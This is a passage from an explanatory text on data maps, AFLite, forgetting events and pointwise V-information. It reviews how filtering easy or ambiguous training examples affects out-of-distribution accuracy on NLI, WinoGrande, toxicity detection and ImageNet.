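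Swayamdipta and colleagues also asked what kind of uncertainty each coordinate reflects. Each example in SNLI's development set has labels from five people, so they trained a model on the training and development sets together and compared its map with how often the annotators agreed. Agreement was high for high-confidence examples and often low for low-confidence ones. Among examples with similar confidence, agreement depended little on variability. They conclude that confidence mostly reflects uncertainty in the example itself, while variability reflects the model's uncertainty.

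"Dataset Cartography" tested these two interpretations against dropout, an established method that estimates uncertainty by repeating a network's predictions with random parts switched off. On WinoGrande's development set, the two methods' estimates had a correlation of about 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability. These correlations are positive but fairly weak, so I would treat the interpretations as rough.

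### Where one region ends and the next begins

A data map has no natural gaps between regions, so researchers have to choose the borders. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on single regions, they used the 33% of examples with the highest variability as the ambiguous subset and the 33% with the lowest confidence as the hard-to-learn subset.

Selecting a fixed share of examples by rank produces a group of that size even if the dataset has fewer examples of the intended kind. WinoGrande has few questions in the bottom left corner of the map, where confidence and variability are both low, so a hard-to-learn group containing a third of the dataset must also include many questions with middling confidence. The hard-to-learn selection also doesn't use variability, although the region is defined as having low variability.

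Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, point out that such groups overlap and leave gaps. RoNLI is a Romanian NLI dataset with 58,114 training pairs, and each of its three groups holds about a third of them. All 3,892 pairs with the two rarest labels are in the hard-to-learn group, and 1,342 of these are also in the ambiguous group. The published counts imply that at least 2,269 pairs are in no group.

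To avoid this, Poesina and colleagues combine both coordinates into one difficulty score:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - \hat{\mu} + \hat{\sigma} & \text{if } \hat{\mu} > 0.5 \\ 3 - \hat{\mu} - \hat{\sigma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The three invented examples score 0.07, 0.70 and 2.93. Sorting by $s$ gives a sensible order from easy to hard, following the bell from the top left, out to the right and back to the bottom left. The distances between scores are less meaningful than the order. Two examples with a variability of 0.24 and confidences of 0.51 and 0.49 are close together on the map, but they score 0.73 and 2.27. No example can score between 1 and 2 because of the bell-shaped bound.

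Another option is to use fixed thresholds. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, split examples into easy, medium, hard and impossible by confidence alone, with "impossible" meaning a confidence of 0.25 or less. Group sizes can then differ between datasets, which makes them informative. But this scheme ignores variability, so it has no ambiguous region.

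These choices matter when comparing studies. Two papers can both report results for "hard" examples and have selected quite different data.

### How much a map depends on the training run and the model

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on WinoGrande with five random seeds, each giving it different starting weights. The average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. At 0.75, one run's values account for about 56% of the variance in another's. That agreement is probably enough to study a region as a whole, but examples near a border can easily fall in a different region when the model is retrained.

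Changing the architecture can also move an example to a different region. The WinoGrande maps from BERT-large and RoBERTa-large look similar, but their regions have different densities and the same question can appear in different places. Weaker models also produce maps with less distinct regions. An example is therefore ambiguous only relative to a particular model, and a map from one model is only a rough guide to which examples will be hard for another.

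### Forgetting events and pointwise V-information

Researchers have proposed many other scores for individual examples, and two of them help show what a data map captures. The older one counts forgetting events, which Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* as changes from a correct to an incorrect prediction. Checking every example after every update to the model would take far too much computation, so they check an example only when it comes up in training, using the prediction the model already makes at that point. The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of forgetting events.

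The second invented example has one forgetting event, between epochs 2 and 3. Its steadily rising version has none, although both have the same place on the map. Forgetting events thus depend on the order of the predictions, which doesn't affect confidence or variability. But they don't reflect the size of each change, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01. The easy example has no forgetting events. Neither does the hard one, because the model never got it right. Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

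The count works best in long training runs. In a run with only five checks per example, it can only be 0, 1 or 2. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the ranking of examples was very stable after 75 epochs. The correlation between counts from two seeds averaged 0.89, and it rose to 0.98 when they compared the total over five seeds with the total over five others. Averaging over several runs would probably make data maps steadier too, but it would take several times as much compute.

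Pointwise V-information, or PVI, measures something different: how much the input helps a given kind of model to predict the label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, compute it by fine-tuning the same pretrained model twice. One copy, $g'$, trains on the inputs and labels as usual. The other copy, $g$, gets an empty input (∅) each time, so it can learn only how common each label is. The score compares the probabilities that they give to the recorded label $y$ of a held-out example:

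$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'(y \mid x) - \log_2 g(y \mid \varnothing)$$

Suppose there are three equally common labels, so $g$ gives each a probability of 1/3. If $g'$ gives the recorded label 0.96, the PVI is 1.53 bits. If $g'$ gives it 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits, which means the prediction would have been better without the input.

Because PVI is measured in bits, it allows comparisons between datasets. BERT's predictions started to go wrong at a similar PVI, about 0.5 bits, in SNLI, MultiNLI and CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical). PVI also allows comparisons between parts of an input, which a data map of full pairs does not. For SNLI's entailment pairs, the full input gave BERT an average of 1.19 bits of usable information about the label, and the hypothesis alone gave 0.57, nearly half as much.

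PVI is quite stable when a dataset has a lot of usable information. On SNLI, the correlation between PVI values was above 0.87 for BERT runs with different seeds and above 0.80 for different models. On CoLA, which has less usable information, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65.

The table compares these scores with AFLite's.

| Score | What it measures | Examples it scores | Main cost |
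| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence and variability | Level and spread of the label's probability over training | Usually training examples | One training run on the full dataset |
| Forgetting events | Changes from a correct to an incorrect prediction | Training examples | One training run, preferably with many epochs |
| PVI | How much the input raises the label's log-probability | Held-out examples | Two fine-tuning runs |
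| AFLite's predictability score | How often classifiers trained on other examples get this one right | Held-out examples | One fine-tuning run on a small sample, plus many linear classifiers |

The training runs counted for PVI are enough to score one held-out set. Scoring a whole training set takes more runs, because each example needs a score from a model that was trained without it.

### Training examples and held-out examples

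The third column of the table shows the main difference between data maps and AFLite. AFLite scores only held-out examples, so memorising an example cannot raise its predictability score, but it can raise the example's confidence on a data map.

AFLite would keep an odd example whose label nothing else in the dataset helps to predict, because its classifiers would mostly get the example wrong and so give it a low predictability score. A large model that trains on the example might give its label probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99 over five epochs. The example's confidence would then be 0.61 and its variability 0.35, which would make it ambiguous. Another 15 epochs at 0.99 would raise its confidence to 0.89. Its coordinates therefore depend on how quickly the model memorises it and when training stops.

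The two methods should mostly agree on examples with a strong shortcut, since a model learns these early and can also predict them from other examples. They are more likely to disagree on unusual examples and wrong labels. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) treats held-out predictions and training dynamics as independent signals for finding label errors, and proposes combining them in future work. How independent these signals are probably depends on how much the model memorises.

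Data maps can also show held-out examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues mapped SNLI's test set by measuring a model's predictions on it after every epoch. PVI closely tracked confidence on this map, and average PVI was highest in the easy-to-learn region and lowest in the hard-to-learn region. But both scores came from held-out examples, so we can't infer whether confidence on training examples would agree with PVI as closely.

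AFLite recalculates its scores after each batch of removals, while a data map is computed once for the full dataset. Removing a region of the map may change the remaining examples' coordinates in the next training run.

### Data maps for large language models

Data maps are harder to build for large language models because the model usually writes a response of many tokens instead of choosing a label, and fine-tuning often lasts only one to three epochs.

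For responses, Qin and colleagues replace the label's probability with a length-normalised one. If the recorded response to prompt $x$ has $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the value for each epoch is

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities keeps long responses from always looking hard. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a joint probability of only 0.006, but a geometric mean of 0.95. However, the geometric mean can hide a low probability on one important token. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token with the actual answer has 0.01, the geometric mean is still about 0.95. For long responses, a data map may therefore mostly show how well the model predicts routine wording.

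*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) uses an ordinary average of token probabilities for tasks with many small labels, such as marking each word's part of speech. This average is less sensitive than the geometric mean to a single low-probability token in a short output. For token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.66 and the geometric mean is 0.21. The researchers also compute maps with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they adapted to produce labels.

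Short training runs are a problem for variability. With one measurement, every example's variability is zero and the map collapses into a line. With two, variability is just half the difference between the two probabilities. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways:

- **Train for longer to make the map.** Qin and colleagues fine-tune Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B for five epochs to get the coordinates, although their final fine-tuning lasts three. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
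- **Measure more often.** Snijders and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for at most three epochs but measured every half epoch, which gives up to six values. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest measuring every few training steps, after skipping the unstable first ones.
- **Use a smaller model.** S2L, a method that Qin and colleagues test for comparison, groups examples by how a small model's loss on them changes. Their version uses a model with 70 million parameters and measures every 500 steps.

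Each of these has a drawback. Extra epochs give the model more chances to memorise examples. Measurements within the first epoch mix predictions on examples the model has already trained on with predictions on examples it hasn't, so an example's early values depend partly on its place in the random training order. A small model's map may not match a large one's, since regions can change with the architecture.

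Qin and colleagues also try to predict the coordinates before anyone has written the responses. They label a random 5% of the prompts, compute the real coordinates for these, and train a small network to predict them from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. On other examples from medical, legal and financial data, the predicted and real values correlated more strongly for confidence (about 0.79 to 0.83) than for variability (about 0.55 to 0.68).

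They then rank examples by a weighted sum of confidence and variability, with a penalty for being far from the median of either. At their default weights, the penalty is small enough that higher confidence or higher variability always raises the score. The top-ranked examples therefore tend to have fairly high confidence and high variability, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues select their ambiguous subset by variability alone.

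## Effects of filtering on accuracy outside the training distribution

If easy examples teach shortcuts, a model trained without them should do better on data where those shortcuts fail. The AFLite and dataset cartography papers both tested this in 2020 on RoBERTa-large. Both found gains, large on HANS but at most a few points on nearly every other test set. Later tests on other tasks and larger language models have been less favourable.

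### AFLite on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on three versions of SNLI: all 550,000 pairs, the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and 182,000 pairs picked at random. They trained five models on each version with different random seeds, then tested them on other datasets without further training. The table gives the models' accuracy on the HANS examples where a word-overlap rule leads to the wrong answer, with the standard deviation across seeds.

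| Rule that fails | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| Subsequence | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
| Constituent | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |

The AFLite models beat the full-data models on all three rules, but some gains are more certain than others. The 18-point gain on subsequence examples is about six times its standard error. The gain on constituent examples is almost as large but only a little over twice its standard error, because the five AFLite models differ so much. Accuracy on both kinds of example is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the filtered models follow these two rules more than half the time.

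In all of these examples, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model that simply became more reluctant to answer "entailment" would therefore score higher here and lower on the other half of HANS, where the rules work. Le Bras and colleagues report results only for the half where the rules fail, so some of the gain could come from this reluctance.

Filtering made little difference on the other tests. Across the four categories of NLI Diagnostics, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on world knowledge, 0.9 on logic and 0.8 on word meaning, but fell by 2.7 on predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom). Le Bras and colleagues also used stress tests, where accuracy rose by 1.2 points on harder reasoning but fell by 1.5 on irrelevant additions and 0.3 on typos. Most of these changes are no larger than the spread between random seeds.

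The procedure for Adversarial NLI was different. Each model was first trained on full or filtered SNLI, then trained further on the Adversarial NLI training data for one of the three rounds and tested on that round.

| First trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SNLI | 58.5% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| AFLite 182,000 | 65.1% | 49.1% | 52.8% |

These runs measure which dataset gives the model a better starting point, not how well the model handles unfamiliar data. Le Bras and colleagues did not include a random subset for comparison or repeat the runs with other seeds. The 6.6-point gain in round 1 is probably real, but the 0.8-point gain in round 2 could easily be chance.

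### What the random subset controls for

Filtering changes both how many examples a model trains on and which ones. The random subset is the same size as the AFLite subset, so comparing the two isolates the effect of which examples are kept. On HANS, training on the AFLite subset gave accuracy 38, 27 and 25 points higher for the three rules. Training on the random subset gave lower accuracy than training on full SNLI for all three, so losing data hurt, but AFLite's choice of examples more than made up for it.

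The random subset's poor result may be partly due to a shorter training run. Every model trained for three epochs, so those trained on 182,000 pairs got a third as many updates as those trained on 550,000. *WANLI* (2022), a paper on a method for making new NLI data, cites evidence that models need more epochs to learn counterexamples to shortcuts. More epochs might have narrowed the gap between the random subset and the full dataset. The difference in training length does not affect the comparison between the random subset and AFLite's, because models trained on either subset got the same number of updates.

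Training on the AFLite subset did not always give the highest accuracy. On the world-knowledge category of NLI Diagnostics, models trained on the random subset scored 56.4%, compared with 53.9% for the AFLite subset and 51.8% for the full dataset.

The control also cannot show which property of the chosen examples helped. AFLite's subset may contain fewer shortcuts than a random one, but its pairs are also harder, and it has many more neutral pairs than contradictions. To separate these explanations, we would need further controls, such as a random subset with the same mix of labels, or a subset of equally hard pairs that still contain the shortcuts.

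The results across tests give some support to the shortcut explanation. In the examples that Le Bras and colleagues print, the sentences in removed pairs share more words than those in retained pairs, and HANS is designed to test reliance on word overlap. If training on harder pairs made RoBERTa better at inference in general, its accuracy on NLI Diagnostics should have improved more than it did.

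### Comparing selection methods on WinoGrande

Swayamdipta and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between AFLite and data maps. They used each of eleven methods to select a third of WinoGrande's 40,399 training questions, trained RoBERTa-large on the selection with three seeds, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They measured in-distribution accuracy on WinoGrande's validation set and out-of-distribution accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC).

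| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| **Easier for the model** | | |
| High confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| High correctness | 70.8% | 84.1% |
| Low variability | 70.1% | 83.7% |
| **Earlier selection methods** | | |
| Most forgetting events | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Active learning, by uncertainty | 75.7% | 85.7% |
| Active learning, by diversity | 74.2% | 86.5% |
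| AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| **Harder for the model** | | |
| Low correctness | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Hard-to-learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The two active-learning methods were designed to choose which unlabeled examples to label. One picks the examples on which a model trained on a small sample makes its least confident predictions, and the other picks examples that are far apart in the model's feature space.

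The ranking fits the prediction. On both tests, every selection of easy questions did worse than a random third, and the ambiguous third did best of all the subsets. On WSC, the ambiguous third also beat the full dataset by 1.6 points. AFLite's selection did better than the random third but worse than the ambiguous and hard-to-learn thirds.

The WSC differences are small for a test of 424 questions. The ambiguous subset's 1.6-point lead over the full dataset is about seven questions, and its lead over AFLite is about four. The sampling error of a single score near 86% is about 1.7 points. This error matters somewhat less because every model answered the same questions, but the spread across seeds, mostly under one point, does not include it. The gap between the ambiguous and high-confidence subsets is about 16 questions, so the evidence that hard questions are better training data than easy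 ones is stronger than the evidence that training on a hard third of the dataset beats training on all of it.

The in-distribution differences are much larger, but models trained on hard questions have an advantage on that test. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that AFLite had already filtered WinoGrande's evaluation questions, whereas they selected their subsets from unfiltered training data. A subset of hard questions therefore resembles the test more closely than a random subset does. Even so, training on any of the subsets gave lower in-distribution accuracy than training on the full dataset.

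### Training on one region of SNLI, MultiNLI or QNLI

For the three other datasets, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared only models trained on the full data, a random third, the hard-to-learn third and the ambiguous third. They tested the SNLI and MultiNLI models on NLI Diagnostics and the QNLI models on Adversarial SQuAD. In the table, "in" means in-distribution accuracy and "out" means out-of-distribution accuracy.

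| Training data | SNLI, in | SNLI, out | MultiNLI, in | MultiNLI, out | QNLI, in | QNLI, out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

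Training on the ambiguous third again gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy, and it lost almost nothing in-distribution. The QNLI result is the most convincing because it is averaged over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points or less, and tested on the 5,324 items of Adversarial SQuAD. The gain of 2.2 points over training on the full dataset therefore means more than 100 additional items classified correctly.

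The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are less reliable because each is the best of three seeds, not the average. The best of three runs is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting it favours whichever training set gives more variable results. If the standard deviation between seeds were two points for the ambiguous subset and one point for the full dataset, the comparison would overstate the subset's advantage by almost a point. The reported advantages are 1.7 and 1.9 points, on a test with 1,105 items.

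Swayamdipta and colleagues did not run AFLite on the other three datasets, so AFLite and dataset cartography can be compared under the same conditions only on WinoGrande.

*Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022), a small follow-up, found a similar pattern. Models trained mostly on ambiguous examples, with few or no hard-to-learn ones, generally did very well out of distribution. Models trained on easy-to-learn examples had nearly perfect in-distribution accuracy. This was not the case on WinoGrande, where AFLite had made the in-distribution test harder.

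*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a way to shift training towards hard examples without deleting any data. The method gives more weight to examples that a weak model gets confidently wrong, most of which are in the hard-to-learn region of a data map. Adjusting the method's training objective trades in-distribution accuracy against out-of-distribution robustness.

*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses data maps to select ambiguous examples from Adversarial SQuAD, then fine-tunes a question-answering model on them. This raises accuracy on Adversarial SQuAD to the level of ordinary SQuAD with fewer added examples than random selection needs. The added examples come from the same collection as the test, so the result is evidence that models learn efficiently from ambiguous examples, but not that these examples help with unfamiliar data.

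### Later tests on other tasks

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared data filtering with several other ways of changing the training data, such as adding a second dataset or making altered copies of the examples. They report that AFLite gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy on NLI. This result is probably not an independent replication, because all ten of their out-of-distribution scores for full SNLI, and nine of the ten for filtered SNLI, match the 2020 figures to the decimal. New training runs would be unlikely to match so closely, since accuracy on some of these tests varies by 7 to 15 points between seeds.

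In new experiments on other tasks, they report that filtering lowered out-of-distribution accuracy in question answering and image classification, while adding data raised it. They had to change the algorithm for question answering, because AFLite works on examples with a fixed set of labels. They split the training data into ten parts, trained a model on nine of them, and had it predict the answers in the tenth from the passage alone, without the question. They counted the examples it answered well as easy. This method filters only once and tests for one kind of shortcut, so its failure is only weak evidence against the original AFLite, which filters in repeated rounds.

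Gokhale and colleagues also tested robustness to small automatic edits of SNLI test items, such as swapped letters or synonyms. The model trained on filtered data did worse on all six kinds of edit than the one trained on full SNLI. But the filtered dataset was only a tenth the size of SNLI, and they did not compare it with a random subset of the same size. The lower robustness could therefore come from having less data, from AFLite's choice of examples, or both.

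In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used 86,000 tweets labeled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on such data learn to treat certain words, such as swear words or the names of minority groups, as signs of toxicity, and they flag harmless tweets in African American English too often. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a third of the data, selected in five ways, including at random. The table shows how often each model wrongly flagged three kinds of harmless tweets, so lower is better.

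| Training data | Minority group named inoffensively | Swear words | African American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Random third | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| AFLite third | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| Ambiguous third | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% |

AFLite was no better than random selection. Training on the hard-to-learn third helped in all three columns and gave the highest overall accuracy (94.5%, against 94.2% for the full dataset). The easy-to-learn third had the strongest association between the listed words and the toxic label, yet the model trained on it had the fewest false positives in the first two columns. A weaker shortcut in the data therefore did not reliably reduce the model's use of it, although the argument for filtering depends on that effect.

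The tweets in this table come from the same collection as the training data. For an out-of-distribution test, Zhou and colleagues used 3,000 sentences from another project. The toxic sentences in this set contain almost no swear words. None of the models trained on filtered data beat the baselines on this test.

Changing labels worked better than selecting examples. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets labeled toxic from African American English into the English more common among white Americans. If a classifier then judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets and cut the false-positive rate on African American English to 12.7%. They present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using it in practice. Still, the result makes sense because if annotators mislabeled a whole dialect,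 the shortcut is in the labels, and a filter can only choose among examples that share the problem.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also used AFLite as a baseline, on the task of working out from a text which of two events happened first. One shortcut is to assume that events happened in the order the text mentions them. Fang and colleagues collected the development examples that go against this and similar patterns in the training data. These conflict examples are not strictly out-of-distribution, but like out-of-distribution examples, they test whether the model still works when the shortcut fails.

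Researchers trained RoBERTa-large on the TORQUE and MATRES datasets and measured F1, a score that penalizes both missed answers and false ones. Micro-F1 pools all predictions, while macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

| Measure | Unfiltered | AFLite | Added counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORQUE, all examples (F1) | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| TORQUE, conflict examples (F1) | 73.6 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
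| MATRES, all examples (micro-F1) | 70.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 |
| MATRES, conflict examples (micro-F1) | 58.0 | 55.1 | 59.9 |
| MATRES, conflict examples (macro-F1) | 31.8 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

On the conflict examples, the only score AFLite raised was macro-F1 on MATRES, by 0.9 points, and it lowered micro-F1 on MATRES as a whole by 6.5 points. The last column shows Fang and colleagues' own method, which uses a language model to write new texts where the events happen in the less usual order. It beat AFLite on every row, so adding examples of this kind was more useful than trying to make them more common by deleting others, as AFLite does.

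### Tests with larger language models

Larger models start from higher accuracy before any filtering. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 98.95% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after training on SNLI. This part was already the easiest of the three for RoBERTa, but a score that high leaves almost no room for filtering to improve it.

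Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, studied data selection for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested it on eleven other NLI datasets. They classed six as challenging because the fine-tuned model scored below 70% on them: the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the WANLI test set, a dataset about implied meanings, and COPA-NLI, which asks which of two causes or effects is more likely.

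| Model and training | SNLI | Six challenging sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, all of SNLI | 92.6% | 42.6% |
| DeBERTa-large, all of SNLI | 93.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 SNLI pairs | 92.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 pairs with more uncertain ones | 92.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% |

The first three models are nearly equal on SNLI but 17 points apart on the challenging sets, so changing the model made far more difference than any selection method. Fine-tuning on SNLI also lowered accuracy on the challenging sets, by about five points for GPT-4o-mini and by eleven for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models without fine-tuning had three worked examples in the prompt and reasoned before answering. Some of the test sets may also have been in the larger models' original training data.

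OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not show how predictions change during training, so Stacey and colleagues could not make a data map. Instead, they fine-tuned a first model, ran it on another 10,000 SNLI pairs, and found the pairs it was most uncertain about, those where its probabilities were spread most evenly over the three labels. They then replaced randomly chosen pairs in the training set with up to 500 of these uncertain pairs per label and fine-tuned a new model. The uncertain pairs are probably similar to the ambiguous ones on a data map.

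With five seeds, accuracy on the challenging sets rose by 1.45 points, which was not statistically significant. With 20 seeds, the gain was smaller (0.9 points) but significant. Accuracy on the five easier sets barely changed (79.8% to 79.9%).

In the runs with 20 seeds, nearly four fifths of the total gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. Accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points on the first and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, and changed by less than 0.2 points on the remaining three sets. When Stacey and colleagues trained on MultiNLI instead, the average gain was again about 1.4 points, but COPA-NLI did not improve and most of the other challenging sets did. So the method seems to help a little on hard tests, but not consistently on the same ones.

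Choosing pairs that the first model had misclassified did not improve accuracy (59.4%, against 59.6% without selection), probably because many of them had wrong labels.

In the most direct test of removing easy examples, Stacey and colleagues found that it gave about the same accuracy as removing examples at random. Their main tests removed pairs at random. Removing the pairs the model was most certain about instead gave 60.7% accuracy on the challenging sets, compared with 61.1% for random removal. In a variant that used GPT-4o-mini's difficulty ratings, removing the easiest pairs gave 60.7% and random removal gave 60.5%. They conclude that adding a few hard examples matters much more than removing a few easy ones. These tests changed at most 15% of the training set, whereas AFLite removed about two thirds of SNLI, so larger removals could still have an effect.

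## What training loses when easy examples are removed

The most ambiguous third of WinoGrande was better training data than a random third. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on smaller, even more ambiguous subsets, the model failed to learn at all below a certain subset size.

### Small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande

"Dataset Cartography" reports training RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of the training questions, and on random subsets of similar sizes. The model learned well from ambiguous subsets of 25% or more, but with 17% or less its accuracy stayed at chance, even after restarts with new random seeds. Accuracy also fell as the random subsets shrank, but the model failed to learn from them only at 1%.

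Dataset size alone cannot explain this result, although large pretrained models often fail to train on small datasets. The 17% subset has about 6,900 questions, and the model could learn from a random 5%, or about 2,000 questions.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then replaced part of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn questions. Replacing a tenth of it (about 690 questions) was enough for the model to learn again, with higher in-distribution accuracy than a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many made accuracy fall again. Out-of-distribution accuracy was equal to or lower than the random subset's, so the mixed subset no longer had the advantage that makes ambiguous examples attractive.

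They did not test why the easy questions help. The data map comes from a run on the full dataset, where the model sees the ambiguous questions alongside thousands of easy ones. Those easy questions may teach it what the task is, and a model trained only on ambiguous questions has to do without them. The ambiguous region also contains some wrong labels, which push the model in contradictory directions and could add to the problem. In either case, a few hundred easy questions would give the model a consistent signal early in training.

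### ImageNet

ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, is the clearest case where losing data outweighs the benefit of filtering. Le Bras and colleagues trained the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on a random 20% of ImageNet, used its features to run AFLite on the rest, and stopped when 40% of ImageNet was left. They then trained new models from scratch and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

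| Training data | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Random 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| AFLite 40% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Removing 60% of the training images at random lowers EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 12.1 points, and using AFLite to choose which images to remove still lowers it by 10.2 points. On SNLI, however, training on only the examples AFLite kept gave higher scores on all three parts of HANS than training on the full dataset.

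Le Bras and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pretraining. RoBERTa has learned a lot about language before it is fine-tuned on NLI data, whereas an image model trained from scratch has to learn everything from the images left after filtering. They add that ImageNet has many classes of uneven size, which makes it harder to find a small subset that covers them all.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) report results in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that fit both parts of this explanation. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that a well-chosen 10% of the data could match or beat the full dataset. Earlier work they cite, which trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, could discard only half the data without losing accuracy. When they trained from scratch on ImageNet, even the best methods could discard only about 20%. Every non-random method also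 made the class sizes more uneven, because some classes consist almost entirely of easy images. To limit this, they guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have if all classes shrank equally. AFLite, as Le Bras and colleagues describe it, has no such guarantee.

Models trained on the smaller ImageNet subsets also took fewer training steps, since every EfficientNet model trained for 350 epochs regardless of dataset size. This probably had little effect on accuracy. When Sorscher and colleagues removed 20% of ImageNet and trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's top five guesses) rose only from 90.2% to 90.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

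ImageNet-A is unusually hard, so Sorscher and colleagues' results on 17 other out-of-distribution image sets are a useful check. They ranked images by how typical they were and treated the most typical as the easiest. A model trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2% accuracy. Models trained without the easiest 10% to 50% of images averaged between 56.0% and 57.8%, and one trained without the hardest 50% averaged 49.8%. Removing easy images therefore seems to do much less harm than removing hard ones, but it did not make the model more robust.

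### When theory favours hard examples

Sorscher and colleagues also studied the choice between easy and hard examples mathematically, in a setting simple enough to solve. Each input $x$ is a list of $N$ random numbers from a normal distribution. A "teacher" with a weight vector $T$ gives it the label $y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x)$, so there are no wrong labels. A "student" of the same linear form has to recover the teacher's rule from $P$ labeled examples. Selection then works in three steps:

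1. Briefly train a probe student, with weights $J$, on all the data.
2. Compute each example's margin, $m = y\,(J \cdot x)$. Examples with a large margin are far on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary and count as easy. Those with a small margin count as hard.
3. Keep a fraction of the examples by margin and train a new student on them.

Which examples are best to keep depends on $P/N$, the number of examples per parameter. Keeping the hardest examples is best when this ratio is high, but when it is low, keeping the easiest is best and keeping the hardest is worse than keeping a random subset. Sorscher and colleagues' intuition is that easy examples show roughly where the decision boundary is, and hard ones refine it. They found the same pattern when they trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 subsets, starting from different amounts of data.

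The ranking also has to be accurate. If the probe's weights are at an angle to the teacher's, the examples nearest the probe's boundary may be far from the true one. At an angle of 10°, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit, and at 20° the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that selection by scores is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

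### How many examples to keep

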